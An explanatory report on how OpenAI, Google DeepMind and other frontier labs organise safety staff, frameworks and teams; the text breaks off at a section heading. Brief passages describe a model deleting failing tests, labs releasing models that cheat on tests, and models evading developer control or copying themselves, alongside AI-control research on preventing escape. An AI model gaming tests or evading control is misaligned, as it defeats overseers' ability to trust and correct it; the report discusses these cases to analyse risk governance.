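# Safety-focused staff at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and how frontier AI labs organise attention to AI risk

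## Who the safety-focused staff are and what the labs have promised

Frontier labs, such as OpenAI (the maker of ChatGPT), Google DeepMind and Anthropic, are companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Each employs people who work on preventing severe harm from AI, or whose concern about it guides much of how they act at work. These safety-focused staff work for companies that build the technology they worry about. The labs have also publicly promised to take certain steps if a model becomes too dangerous, and they would need these staff to carry out most of those promises.

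### Basic terms

California's Senate Bill 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. The law firm Goodwin (2025) describes it as the first frontier AI safety law in the United States. According to the copy of the statute in AGORA, a public database of AI policy documents, a frontier developer is anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 computing operations (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). A "large" frontier developer is one that also had revenues above $500 million in the previous year.

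The same statute defines catastrophic risk, a phrase people in the field often use loosely. It means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. In that incident, the model must give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, commit a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evade the control of its developer or user. A model that coached an amateur through releasing a lethal virus would be an example. Many safety researchers are also thinking of a larger risk, that humanity permanently loses control of AI, which they call an existential risk.

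Alignment is research on making AI systems reliably do what their developers and users intend. A model that is asked to fix a program that fails its tests, and deletes the tests instead, shows a small failure of alignment. Responsibility work means reviewing models for misuse and for harms to users and society, such as checking before launch whether a chatbot gives teenagers dangerous dieting advice. Labs often give the two jobs to different teams.

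A safety framework is a lab's published rules on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do when a model reaches them. Under OpenAI's framework, for instance, a model that can give a novice meaningful help in making a known biological weapon needs strong safeguards before release. Safety culture is the shared habits and expectations that determine whether people report dangers and whether anyone acts on the reports. In a good safety culture, an engineer who finds a flaw in a safety test the night before a launch reports it, and the lab delays the launch.

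### Three groups that people often confuse

In news stories about AI labs, "safety staff" can mean quite different people. Some study how humans could lose control of AI systems that do not exist yet, and how people could supervise a machine that understands more than they do. Much of their work concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), which OpenAI defines as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work.

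Other staff test and safeguard the models the company sells now. They check whether a model can help with a cyberattack, build filters, and look for abuse by customers. The two jobs overlap. In *Exodus at OpenAI*, a Fortune article about departures from the company, Goldman (2024) noted that AGI safety researchers had come up with some of the most effective ways to stop existing models from writing malware or explaining how to make bioweapons.

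Some employees in other jobs also care about AI risk, such as an engineer who speeds up training runs or a lawyer who joined because of the company's mission. They are the hardest to count because no job title identifies them, but they too can sign a letter or object in a meeting.

Confusing these groups leads to arguments in which both sides are right. In Goldman's article, Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI governance researcher, described an exodus of people working on AGI safety. An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the company was proud of its record of providing the "most capable and safest AI systems". A lab can lose many of its loss-of-control researchers and still increase its total safety headcount by hiring more people to safeguard current products.

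California law makes a related distinction. *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, an analysis by the legal research institute LawAI, explains that the law protects every employee who reports a violation of the statute. Only "covered employees", those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, are protected when they report a catastrophic risk that breaks no law. An engineer on a product team probably falls outside that definition. It is less clear whether a researcher who studies hypothetical future models is covered, and LawAI considers the scope of the term ambiguous.

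Goldman reported in 2024 that the prominent AI researchers Andrew Ng, Fei-Fei Li and Yann LeCun considered the focus on AI's threat to humanity overhyped and AGI still decades away. Researchers with such views also work in the industry, so safety-focused staff have to persuade colleagues who may not share their concern.

### How concern about risk entered the labs

DeepMind started in London in 2010 to build general AI systems, and at least one founder, Shane Legg, already thought such systems could be dangerous. A year later, he gave a candid interview about what might go wrong to Less Wrong, a web forum with a long-standing interest in AI risk, according to NZEdge's *In the Head of AI Scientist Shane Legg*. In *System Two Safety*, a talk to other researchers, Legg (2023) said he had been thinking about AGI safety for about 20 years. He proposed that a safe AGI should be at least as ethical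 as a competent, highly ethical person, and conceded that one might want to aim higher.

Another founder, Mustafa Suleyman, cared more about holding the company to account. A *Book review* on LessWrong of *The Infinity Machine*, Mallaby's history of DeepMind, describes him as the leader most eager to make Google, which had bought the company, agree to an ethics and safety board. Google later merged DeepMind with Google Brain, a lab that Google DeepMind says began in 2011 by exploring how AI could transform Google's products. Competition also changed the mood. The review quotes Mallaby's view that the incentives to move gradually "crumbled" once consumers had embraced ChatGPT. Some months later, Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, told Mallaby that this was "wartime".

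OpenAI's founders built their concern into the company's legal form by setting it up as a nonprofit in 2015. Its mission statement for 2016 and 2017, which Fortune (2026) found in the company's filings, included helping the world build safe AI "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". Sam Altman, now chief executive, said in 2017 that the founders never wanted to make decisions for the benefit of shareholders. Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter*, from a campaign against OpenAI's later restructuring, cites that remark in criticising the company. OpenAI now has a for-profit business under a nonprofit foundation. Ebrahim, a critic quoted by Fortune, objects that neither body's mission explicitly mentions safety and says this will make it hard to hold their boards accountable for it.

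Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021. The company describes itself as safety-focused, and in September 2023 it published the first safety framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy. Anthropic also became another possible employer for safety-minded staff at other labs.

### What the labs have promised

In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI declared that its primary fiduciary duty is to humanity and that it will do the research needed to make AGI safe. OpenAI also promises that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" comes close to building AGI first, it will stop competing with that project and start assisting it. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the project succeeds within two years.

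This promise leaves nearly every judgement to OpenAI, which decides whether a rival is close to building AGI and safety-conscious enough, and would settle the details "in case-by-case agreements". The Charter also makes a commitment that is in tension with this promise. It says OpenAI must be at the cutting edge of AI capabilities, because advocacy on policy and safety alone would not be enough to influence what AGI does to society.

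It is unclear whether the stop-and-assist promise still holds. A table by Not For Private Gain lists it, along with the rest of the Charter, as having survived OpenAI's 2025 restructuring, and OpenAI keeps the Charter on its website. In *Our principles*, Altman (2026) set out five newer principles without repeating the promise. He wrote instead that he expected periods when OpenAI would need to work with governments and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious safety problems before going further. He did not specify what would trigger this cooperation or commit OpenAI to stop competing.

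On 30 November 2026 Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed industry-wide limits on how far AI may surpass human abilities, according to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026). Developers would have to show at each threshold that their safeguards are good enough. At the first, they would have to show that they can reliably monitor a model's behaviour. Altman and Brockman also said they would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control over the future, and called on other labs to commit to the same. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) quotes Altman calling the plan a "high-level idea" whose details will matter a lot.

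The broadest promise is the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which Britain and South Korea announced at a summit in Seoul on 21 May 2024. Sixteen companies agreed to them, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. The commitments are voluntary (AGORA, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024*, 2024). Each company promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France in early 2025. The framework had to set thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable unless adequately reduced. If no safeguard could keep the risk below the threshold, the company would "not develop or deploy a model or system at all".

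The signatories may change their approach as the science develops, provided they explain the change publicly, and they may withhold commercially sensitive information. Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Prize winner, welcomed the agreement in the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024), but said that regulation would obviously have to accompany it. Four more companies joined later, bringing the total to twenty. Twelve of them had published a framework by about the end of 2025, according to *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a list by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. IBM and Samsung had published related documents, and the other six, including Mistral AI and Zhipu AI, had published neither.

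### How a safety framework works

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) describes the pattern that the twelve companies' frameworks share. A lab starts with a threat model, a plausible route from something a model can do to a catastrophe, and uses it to set a capability threshold. It then tests its models during training and before release, and tries to draw out everything they can do, since a test that missed capabilities would understate the danger. If a model reaches the threshold, the lab must protect the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained system, which a thief could copy) and restrict what users can get from it. If those protections are inadequate, the lab stops deployment or development.

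OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two levels. A model at the High level could significantly increase an existing danger, and OpenAI must have safeguards in place before deploying it. A model at the Critical level could create a new kind of danger, and OpenAI must have safeguards in place even while developing it. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework uses "Critical Capability Levels" for misuse, the automation of AI research, and misalignment.

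All twelve companies address accountability and how they will update their policies. METR found conditions for halting deployment in only nine frameworks and for halting development in eight. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic include both. However, *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), an assessment of twelve developers, found many commitments too vague for an outsider to tell whether a company had kept them. The policies also change often. METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions of Anthropic's policy since September 2023, five of them from February 2026 or later.

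California has made part of this binding. A large frontier developer must now publish a framework and comply with it, must justify any material change within 30 days, and may not make materially false statements about its compliance. But the company still writes the framework, and the law does not settle how demanding it should be.

### Who would have to carry the promises out

Suppose a test shows, a week before launch, that a model has reached a threshold. Someone has to have designed that test, and someone has to believe the result. Security engineers have to protect the weights, and other engineers have to build safeguards and check that they work. A person with authority over the launch has to accept the delay.

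The companies' rules usually give testing and launch decisions to different people. At Amazon, the team that runs the tests reports a crossed threshold to the senior vice president for model development, the chief security officer and the lawyers, and senior leadership decides whether to launch. Microsoft leaves the final decision to executive officers or their delegates, and Cohere, a smaller developer, leaves it to the chief scientist. The 2025 version of Anthropic's policy that METR quotes made a Responsible Scaling Officer responsible for ensuring that the company designed and implemented the policy well, and it let staff report breaches to that officer anonymously. Safety-focused staff therefore mostly supply information and advice, and their influence depends on what executives do with it.

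The Seoul signatories promised to assign roles, responsibilities and "sufficient resources" for this work, without saying how much is sufficient. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI is more detailed. The European Commission describes the code's safety chapter as relevant only to the few providers of the most advanced models. Under that chapter, signatories should divide responsibility for overseeing, managing, monitoring and independently checking risk among the board, executives and operational teams, and should promote a "healthy risk culture". According to a summary by ASIS International, an association of security professionals, the code's examples include leaders who set the tone, staff independent enough to assess risks without bias, and reporting channels that people use and managers answer.

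Researchers who study accidents in other industries would regard that last request as the difficult one. Safety engineers rank organisations on a scale from "pathological", where people deny problems and blame each other, to "generative", where they look for hidden faults before an accident. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) recommends that auditors of AI companies look for generative behaviour as well as written policies. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026), which draws on the history of technological disasters, warns against treating culture as a component that a company can install. On this view, culture affects which safety actions employees see as available and legitimate, but people still have to take them. Its recommendations include bringing in critics who dwell on worst cases during development, though a lab may employ many such critics and still have managers who listen to them without acting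 on what they say.

### The question and the evidence

A simple comparison between labs cannot show whether safety-focused staff change what a lab does, because a company whose leaders already worry about risk will probably both hire more safety researchers and behave more cautiously. The staff's successes are also hard to see. If an employee talks a manager out of a bad launch, the public may notice nothing, whereas a resignation in protest makes the news.

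Several kinds of evidence still help answer the question. Company records show which teams and committees exist and what powers they have on paper. Headcounts and surveys give a rough idea of how many people do the work and what they believe, and open letters show what employees will say publicly under their own names. People who leave can describe meetings that outsiders never see, though they may have grievances, and those who stay have reasons to be discreet. The most direct evidence comes from occasions when keeping a safety commitment would have delayed a lab or cost it money, and from outside evaluators who have examined what the lab did.

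## Arguments for and against putting safety staff inside AI labs

People who worry about an AI catastrophe have long disagreed about whether to work for the companies that might cause one. *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023, revised 2024), a guide from the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, says that a lab job may be the most useful thing some readers could do, but that other lab jobs may be extremely harmful.

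### The case for working inside

The basic argument for putting safety staff inside labs assumes that a few companies will build the most powerful models whether or not people worried about AI risk join them. Safety methods protect people only when someone applies them to those models, and outsiders usually can't. A lab that employs people who care about catastrophic risk should therefore be less dangerous than the same lab without them.

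Working inside a lab may give safety staff stronger models than the public has, more computing power and better collaborators. *Reasons for and against working on technical AI safety*, a post by someone about to join a lab's safety team, adds that insiders can get their ideas adopted more easily. An outside researcher has to hope that someone at the lab reads a paper and is persuaded to change their work, while inside the lab it is some manager's job to make that case. Insiders may also see a danger first, and 80,000 Hours lists credible warnings about a lab's own models among the benefits a responsible lab could provide.

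*Ten people on the inside* (Shlegeris, 2025) applies the argument to a lab that hardly cares about misalignment. Buck Shlegeris works at Redwood Research, which studies how to prevent AI systems from doing damage even if they are misaligned. He imagines a rushed company with ten employees who take misalignment seriously. They have little political capital, so letting them work must be easier for the company than firing them. Their safety measures must use few resources and must not make anyone else's job harder, or colleagues will undo them.

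Shlegeris sometimes imagines the ten having 3% of the company's computing power. They could use it to collect concrete evidence of danger, make it harder for an AI to escape, and try to produce a model that people could reasonably trust with further decisions. He thinks they could reduce the risk substantially if they were very thoughtful. He also wants researchers outside the company to develop methods that such a group would have the resources to use.

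The best reply to his post is a comment from someone drawing on experience at Google, who thought there were "approximately zero useful things" that make nobody's work harder. In a big company, even finding out what another team is doing means bothering somebody. The commenter also lowered the estimate of the ten people's share of computing power to about 0.3%, because they might be 1% of the researchers and managers would probably value their work less than that of other teams. But the commenter conceded that useful safety work was possible even with that share, and that the ten could probably check records of how staff use the company's models without annoying many people.

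Other commenters raised problems that more computing power would not solve. The company might decide that people who worry about misalignment cause trouble and stop hiring them, or it might move its riskiest project to a small trusted group. Even a defender of the post agreed that some of the ten would need political skill that is unusual among safety researchers. The claim that ten is better than zero still holds, but it depends a lot on who the ten are.

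In November 2025, Joe Carlsmith left Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker, to help Anthropic design the character of its AI model, Claude. In a public explanation of the move, he put the chance that technology like Anthropic's destroys humanity's future at at least 10%. He wrote that no company had an adequate plan for building superintelligence, and that a wiser world would not let any of them try yet.

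He joined anyway because he thinks labs can do some valuable things better than outsiders can, such as setting an example in testing for danger, sharing evidence of danger and supporting regulation. He considers Anthropic unusually likely to do these things and thinks this probably outweighs its contribution to the race, though he is less sure than he would like to be. He also distinguishes whether Anthropic does good from whether he would do good there, since a person can reduce the harm done by a harmful organisation.

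Carlsmith was going to work on the document that describes how Claude should behave. He gives some weight to the objection to this job that most of the danger may come from models that disobey such documents. But he replies that a badly written document could also cause a catastrophe, and that the line between obeying and disobeying it may be blurry.

He had also worried that a lab job would change what he said or believed. He agreed with Anthropic that he would need approval only for writing about his work there, and he planned to manage his finances so that he could leave. He admits that informal pressure could still affect him. He mostly accepts the complaint that Anthropic already employs too much of the field's talent, but goes ahead anyway. Shlegeris says his own argument does not apply to Anthropic, because many people there would try to put reasonable safety measures in place. If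 Shlegeris is right, an additional safety researcher is most valuable at the labs that have the fewest, though working there is probably also hardest.

80,000 Hours says that wanting to influence a lab's culture or decisions probably shouldn't be a big reason to take a job there. An earlier version of its advice, *Should you work at a leading AI company?*, listed the chance to shape a lab's approach to governance, security and standards among the main benefits. The argument for working inside a lab is more convincing for people who will build something there than for people who hope to change their employer's mind.

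### The case that insiders speed the race

Alignment research makes models more useful, and customers pay for useful models. The money lets labs build more powerful models sooner, which leaves less time to make them safe. Critics conclude that safety researchers at labs can hasten the catastrophe they fear.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback is the standard example of safety work that may also speed up AI. People compare a model's answers, and developers train the model to produce answers like the preferred ones. 80,000 Hours notes that the method is widely considered an alignment technique and has arguably sped up the whole field. Remmelt Ellen (2024), in *Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research at AGI labs*, argues that methods for inspecting and aligning models generally help companies turn them into products. He adds that research on dangerous capabilities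 can give colleagues ideas for building them. Some people go further and think speeding up AI is never acceptable while nobody has a plan to make it safe.

In reply, 80,000 Hours guesses that much alignment research still reduces risk on balance, even when it speeds up the field, but acknowledges that people disagree strongly about which research has had that effect. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022) proposes a more precise standard, that safety researchers should improve safety relative to capabilities. A method that helps a model spot unusual inputs without making it more capable clearly meets that standard, but one that makes the model better at everything, including spotting unusual inputs, may not. A safety team that mostly produces methods of the second kind is doing much the same job as its colleagues working on capabilities.

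Labs can blur this distinction, deliberately or not. *Safetywashing* (2024) describes how companies present gains in capability as progress in safety by reporting safety scores that rise with capability anyway. For instance, a more capable model may be more truthful but also more useful to someone making a weapon. Safety scores that improve with every model therefore do not by themselves show that a lab's safety staff caused the improvement.

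### The case that insiders give cover

A lab can benefit from its safety staff even if it ignores their advice. Ellen argues that looking serious about safety helps labs recruit idealistic researchers, lobby politicians and sell to consumers. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (2024), which is not hostile to the labs, also predicts that a good reputation for safety will attract talent and customers. If having worried experts at a lab reassures the public, but those experts can't stop dangerous development, their presence makes that development easier.

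Critics of corporate ethics programmes were warning about "ethics-washing" before the current debate about AI catastrophe. *Competing Visions of Ethical AI* (2026) summarises research on this practice, in which ethics improves a company's reputation without constraining it, while product plans and release dates determine what the company does. Astral Codex Ten's *The Broader Fossil Fuel Community* contrasts environmentalists, who treat oil companies as opponents, with people who believe AI could end the world, who often work for and befriend the companies building it. The essay supposes these people think that building AI and aligning it go together, just as building aeroplanes and preventing crashes do.

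A commenter under Ellen's post gave the most common reply. If a worried researcher turns down the job, someone less skilled and less worried will take it, and the company will still advertise its safety work. The commenter added that beliefs within an organisation tend to converge, so it matters how many people in it argue that the technology could be deadly. The commenter even favoured taking jobs that advance capabilities, because managers find it easier to dismiss an alarmed safety specialist than an alarmed engineer.

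Ellen replied that this argument treats the decision as if only one person were making it. He argued that if 80,000 Hours and similar groups stopped recommending lab jobs, a whole community would notice that the labs had broken their side of the bargain, and might start trying to restrict them. 80,000 Hours disagreed and continued to list such jobs. Ellen may be right that a boycott would have effects that a single refusal would not, but this gives an individual applicant a reason to refuse only if many others are likely to do the same.

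Carlsmith published his disagreements with Anthropic so that nobody would mistake his joining for full approval. This helps people who read his explanation, but many more will only hear that another prominent person worried about AI risk has joined.

### How much does one hire add?

An invented example shows how replacement and acceleration interact. Ana and Ben apply for the same post on a lab's safety team. Ana would do 10 units of useful safety work in a year, and Ben, the runner-up, would do 8. Hiring Ana adds only 2 units, because the lab would otherwise have hired Ben.

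Suppose also that the world has the equivalent of 365 researchers as good as Ana. Together they do 10 units of work a day, and they need as much time as possible before someone builds a dangerous system. If the system arrives one day earlier, the field loses 10 units. Ana's advantage over Ben disappears if hiring her instead of him brings the system forward by a fifth of a day, or about five hours.

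Ben would probably speed things up as well, however. If his effect on the lab's speed is also 80% of Ana's, replacement reduces the harm as much as the benefit:

| | Ana | Ben | Effect of hiring Ana instead of Ben |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety work in a year | +10 | +8 | +2 |
| Net result if Ana's work speeds up the lab by half a day | +5 | +4 | +1 |
| Net result if Ana's work speeds up the lab by two days | −10 | −8 | −2 |

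Ben's ability makes Ana's decision matter less, but it can't make a harmful job good. With these numbers, the job does good if a year of Ana's work speeds up the lab by less than a day. The calculation changes if Ana would cause some harm that Ben would not. For example, if she is famous and her arrival would reassure regulators when Ben's would not, her taking the job adds all of that reassurance but only a fifth of the safety work.

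The example leaves out what Ana and Ben would do otherwise. Ben might do good work at a nonprofit after the lab rejects him, and so might Ana if she never applied. 80,000 Hours gives another reason to doubt that such calculations are useful. Labs hire quickly and pay very well, which suggests they are short of talented people, so a lab may hire an extra good applicant without turning someone else away. In that case Ana adds nearly all of her 10 units, along with nearly all of any acceleration she causes.

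### Separate teams and embedded teams

A lab that hires safety staff has to decide whom they report to. The argument for a separate team is that executives benefit from launches, and employees whom they appoint, pay and can dismiss will hesitate to obstruct a launch. A board can overrule a chief executive about a safety problem only if it learns of the problem, so it needs to hear from people whom the chief executive doesn't control.

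Caputo (2024), in *What AI Labs Can Learn From Independent Agencies About Self-Regulation*, found this weakness in OpenAI's rules at the time. The company's leaders appointed the group that reviewed dangerous test results, no rule protected its members from removal, and the board relied on the group for information. Caputo's model is the Federal Reserve, whose governors serve staggered 14-year terms and can be removed only for cause. He suggests that a lab's board should approve appointments to its safety bodies, that members should be protected from removal, and that the lab should pay for these bodies from a fund that doesn't depend on the lab's growth.

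Ordinary companies have a milder version of the same idea. *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (2022) recommends a final layer of internal auditors who check everyone else's work on risk and report directly to the board. *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (2023) also favours such auditors but acknowledges that they slow the company down, can come under senior managers' influence, and are useful only if they can recognise bad practices. Requiring a chief executive to give the head of safety a stronger power, such as a veto over launches, could also backfire, because the chief executive may choose someone unlikely to use it.

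The argument for embedding safety researchers with developers is that they can influence a product's design while it is still easy to change. Reviewers who arrive a week before launch find impatient colleagues and a nearly finished product that is hard to change. When OpenAI put its safety teams under a research executive in 2026, its chief research officer, Mark Chen, wanted safety work to have "an earlier and more direct role", according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again*. Safety experts had told The Information in 2024 that isolating an earlier OpenAI team might have been a mistake, partly because separation can create an us-versus-them dynamic.

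Some evidence from outside the frontier labs supports the point about timing. *Making the Right Thing* (2025) looked at teams choosing between early ideas for AI products. When people discussed ethical risks together with commercial goals, the risks often took precedence, and the teams rejected some ideas mainly because of them. Ordinarily, ethics tends to be an extra task that staff avoid when deadlines are tight. But a company loses little by dropping an early idea, while a frontier lab that shelves a finished model loses far more, so the study doesn't show whether embedded staff could stop a launch.

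Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* (2024) gives a reason to be suspicious when a company dissolves a separate safety team. It describes a pattern at Meta, Google and Twitter in which the company hires idealists to build safeguards, loses interest and gradually cuts their funding. After some of them protest in public, the company breaks up the team and announces that the work is now everyone's responsibility. On an organisation chart, this can look the same as a sincere attempt to involve safety staff earlier.

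The two arguments are compatible. A lab could have embedded researchers who shape a model during development and independent reviewers who can go to the board before a launch. The dispute becomes serious when a lab has only one safety group and moves it into the development teams, because the staff gain early influence but may become less able to say no.

### Lessons from nuclear power and aviation

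Other dangerous industries have more experience than AI labs with employees who report problems. *Unsafe at any AUC*, a 2026 paper on technological disasters, applies lessons from those industries to AI. Its authors, one of whom works at Google Research, reject the framing of existential risk from AI, so they would disagree with many safety-focused staff about what to fear. The paper is still useful for understanding how organisations come to ignore warnings.

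Before the space shuttle Challenger exploded in 1986, a few engineers repeatedly warned against launching in the cold, but pressure at NASA and its contractor overrode their warnings. The sociologist Diane Vaughan called the underlying process the "normalization of deviance", in which people get used to a fault because nothing terrible has happened yet. An AI lab would be doing the same if it found a model cheating on tests, released it without incident, and then worried less when the next model cheated.

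Risk staff can also adjust their own warnings. At Silicon Valley Bank, an internal test showed that a rise in interest rates could badly hurt the bank. The risk department responded by changing assumptions in its model. About two and a half years later, after interest rates had risen, the bank sold bonds at a loss and collapsed in a run.

Researchers use the term "high-reliability organisations" for groups that manage dangerous technology with few accidents. These groups treat small irregularities as warnings and have people check each other's work. Many people are responsible for noticing danger, but everyone knows who makes the decision. After a failure, investigators try to fix the system before looking for someone to blame. In aviation, a good safety culture allows a junior pilot to override a senior one when safety requires it.

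Appointing a few critics is not enough to give a lab these habits. Experiments have found that an assigned devil's advocate has little effect when the others know the dissent is a formality. *Unsafe at any AUC* argues that critics need independence, information, protection from retaliation and influence over decisions. The organisation must also agree beforehand to treat certain concerns as decisive, so that nobody reopens the question under pressure. The thresholds in a safety framework could work this way if the lab defines them clearly enough and can't easily revise them just before a launch.

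Nuclear regulators put the burden of proof on the builder. American rules require reactor designers to show that they expect core damage less than once in 10,000 years. *Affirmative safety* (Wasil, Clymer and colleagues, 2024) proposes that AI developers should also have to show that their risks are below limits set by a regulator. Its illustrative limit for a major disaster involving AI-enabled biological weapons is 1 in 100,000. Employees who doubt a model's safety may otherwise have to prove that it is dangerous, but under such a rule their unanswered doubts would be a reason to wait. Meeting the requirement would be harder for AI developers because engineers understand reactors much better than anyone understands large AI models. Wasil and colleagues acknowledged in 2024 that research into the inner workings of models had not yet produced findings that could meaningfully strengthen a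 developer's case for safety.

In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman argued that people in a declining organisation can leave, which he called exit, or try to change it from within, which he called voice. The possibility of exit can strengthen voice, because managers listen more carefully to people they might lose. But those who care most about quality often leave first, depriving the organisation of its best critics. Loyalty can persuade these critics to stay and fight for change, though sometimes they stay too long.

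Safety researchers at labs can complain internally, or leave and speak publicly, as Jacob Coxon did when he resigned from Anthropic and accused it and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives", according to Fortune (2026). Shlegeris usually advises people against leaving a lab that has very few safety staff. 80,000 Hours thinks complaints, whistleblowing and resignations will often make no difference, and could backfire. It also warns that some employees find it hard to leave when they think they should, because their pay rewards them for staying. Managers who know this have less reason to fear that a well-paid critic will quit.

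### What each argument predicts

Evidence that safety staff reduce risk through technical work would include specific safeguards, in use at the labs, that those staff designed and that would otherwise have come later or not at all. It would also include warnings from employees about dangerous models before outsiders knew of the problem. A long list of published safety papers would be weaker evidence, because a lab that only wanted a good reputation would publish them too.

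If safety work mainly speeds up the AI race, labs would likely give the most staff and computing power to safety research that improves their products. Their scientists would likely struggle to get either for research with no commercial use, even when they consider it important. Models would follow instructions more reliably in everyday use without becoming safer relative to their capabilities.

If the cover argument is right, labs will mention their safety staff to customers and politicians but launch on schedule even when those staff object. Labs' support for the teams should also rise and fall with public attention. Even one costly delay that a lab accepted because of its safety staff and did not advertise would be strong evidence against this view.

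Separate safety teams are likely to have visible conflicts with the rest of the lab and occasionally stop a launch. Embedded teams are likely to prompt changes early and have few late disputes, so outsiders would struggle to tell an effective embedded team from one that nobody listened to. Only someone with access to the lab's internal records, such as an evaluator, could tell the difference.

Safety-culture research examines smaller events, such as whether a junior employee reports an odd test result, whether a manager acts on it, and what happens to the employee's career afterwards. Hirschman's theory predicts that if the most worried people resign first, internal objections should become rarer, even if the lab has become no safer.

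## How OpenAI has organised its safety work

Since 2023 OpenAI has closed three named safety teams, and it denies a report that it closed a fourth. In July 2026 it put its remaining safety teams under a research executive. Its rules for releasing a model have changed much less. A staff committee advises on whether a model is safe enough, the chief executive or a delegate decides, and directors of OpenAI's nonprofit can overrule the decision.

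| Team | Purpose | Leaders | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety Systems | Safeguards for models in use, later also alignment work and tests for dangerous capabilities | Lilian Weng, Johannes Heidecke from 2024, Saachi Jain from July 2026 | Under a research executive since July 2026 |
| Superalignment | Controlling AI much more capable than people | Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike | Closed May 2024 |
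| Preparedness | Testing new models for catastrophic risks | Aleksander Mądry, Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, Dylan Scandinaro | Disputed since August 2026 |
| AGI Readiness | Advice on whether OpenAI and the world were ready for AGI | Miles Brundage | Closed October 2024 |
| Mission Alignment | Promoting OpenAI's mission | Joshua Achiam | Closed early 2026 |

### From small research groups to three teams

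OpenAI's early safety research came from small groups within its research staff. Paul Christiano, who helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, led the group that worked on aligning language models until he left in early 2021. Heidecke, who later ran much of OpenAI's safety work, joined that year as a safety analyst, according to The Next Web.

By the end of 2023, OpenAI had divided its safety work by how distant the danger was. The Safety Systems team handled models that people were already using, according to *OpenAI Revamps Safety Protocol*, an article about that year's changes. If customers found a wording that made ChatGPT write convincing scam emails, Safety Systems would have been responsible for fixing the problem.

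OpenAI's Preparedness team, created in October 2023, examined the most advanced models before release. Infobae's *OpenAI elimina el equipo dedicado a analizar los riesgos* (2026) lists its original subjects as persuasion, cybersecurity, chemical and biological weapons, and models' ability to copy themselves and adapt without human help. That December, OpenAI published a trial version of its Preparedness Framework. According to the summary in AGORA's *OpenAI Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, the framework established a Preparedness team and the Safety Advisory Group, a committee drawn from several parts of the company.

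The team gave each model a score from low to critical in each category, once after training and again after developers had tried to reduce the risks. A model's worst category determined its overall score, so a low score on persuasion couldn't offset a high one on biological weapons.

Superalignment worked on the problem furthest in the future, which was how people could control AI systems much more capable than themselves. OpenAI had announced the team a few months before Preparedness and pledged it 20% of the company's computing power. Leike led it with Sutskever, who was a co-founder of OpenAI and its chief scientist at the time.

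### The teams that closed

OpenAI dissolved its Superalignment team in May 2024, after both leaders left. Some of the team's researchers moved to other groups. Alignment research continued, at first under John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder who left for Anthropic that August. But OpenAI no longer had a separate team whose leaders could ask for people and computing power for this work alone.

OpenAI closed its AGI Readiness team in October 2024, when Brundage resigned. The team had advised the company on its own and the world's readiness for increasingly powerful AI. It had no formal role in approving models, so closing it did not change the release process.

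Altman announced the Mission Alignment team on 25 September 2024. According to Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team*, the team's purpose was to promote OpenAI's stated mission of ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity. Achiam led the team and reported directly to Altman. In early 2026 OpenAI moved the team's seven employees elsewhere and gave Achiam the title of chief futurist. By mid-August he had left the company.

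Mission Alignment was a small group concerned with whether OpenAI was living up to its purpose. The Next Web calls it the successor to Superalignment, but Superalignment was a technical research programme and had little in common with it besides the word "alignment". We therefore can't infer much from Mission Alignment's closure about how much OpenAI was spending on alignment research. The closure does show that reporting to the chief executive didn't give a team much security.

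Two of the three teams closed when their leaders left. The teams may have depended on a few senior people and had little support elsewhere in the company. The leaders may instead have left because the company had already stopped supporting their work, and the dates fit both explanations.

### How Preparedness lost its independence

In a report for the Paris AI summit, OpenAI (2025) described three kinds of safety team. Preparedness identified and forecast dangerous capabilities. Other researchers worked on safety and alignment, which included making models reliable and getting them to follow human intent. Platform safety teams wrote the rules for users, watched for abuse, acted against offenders and told the other safety teams what they had learned.

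The Preparedness team had already begun to lose its leaders. OpenAI moved Mądry, the team's first head, to another job in July 2024 without announcing it. Candela had also left the team by the spring of 2025, when an OpenAI spokesperson said that several teams now shared preparedness work. Several teams were therefore already sharing this work before newspapers reported in 2026 that OpenAI had divided it up.

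In December 2025 OpenAI advertised for a new head of preparedness to lead the "technical strategy and execution" of the framework. The post was within Safety Systems, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI hiring senior preparedness lead as AI safety scrutiny grows* (2025). Scandinaro, whom OpenAI hired from Anthropic, took the post in February 2026. Preparedness again had a single head, who now worked within the larger safety organisation.

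### The July 2026 reorganisation

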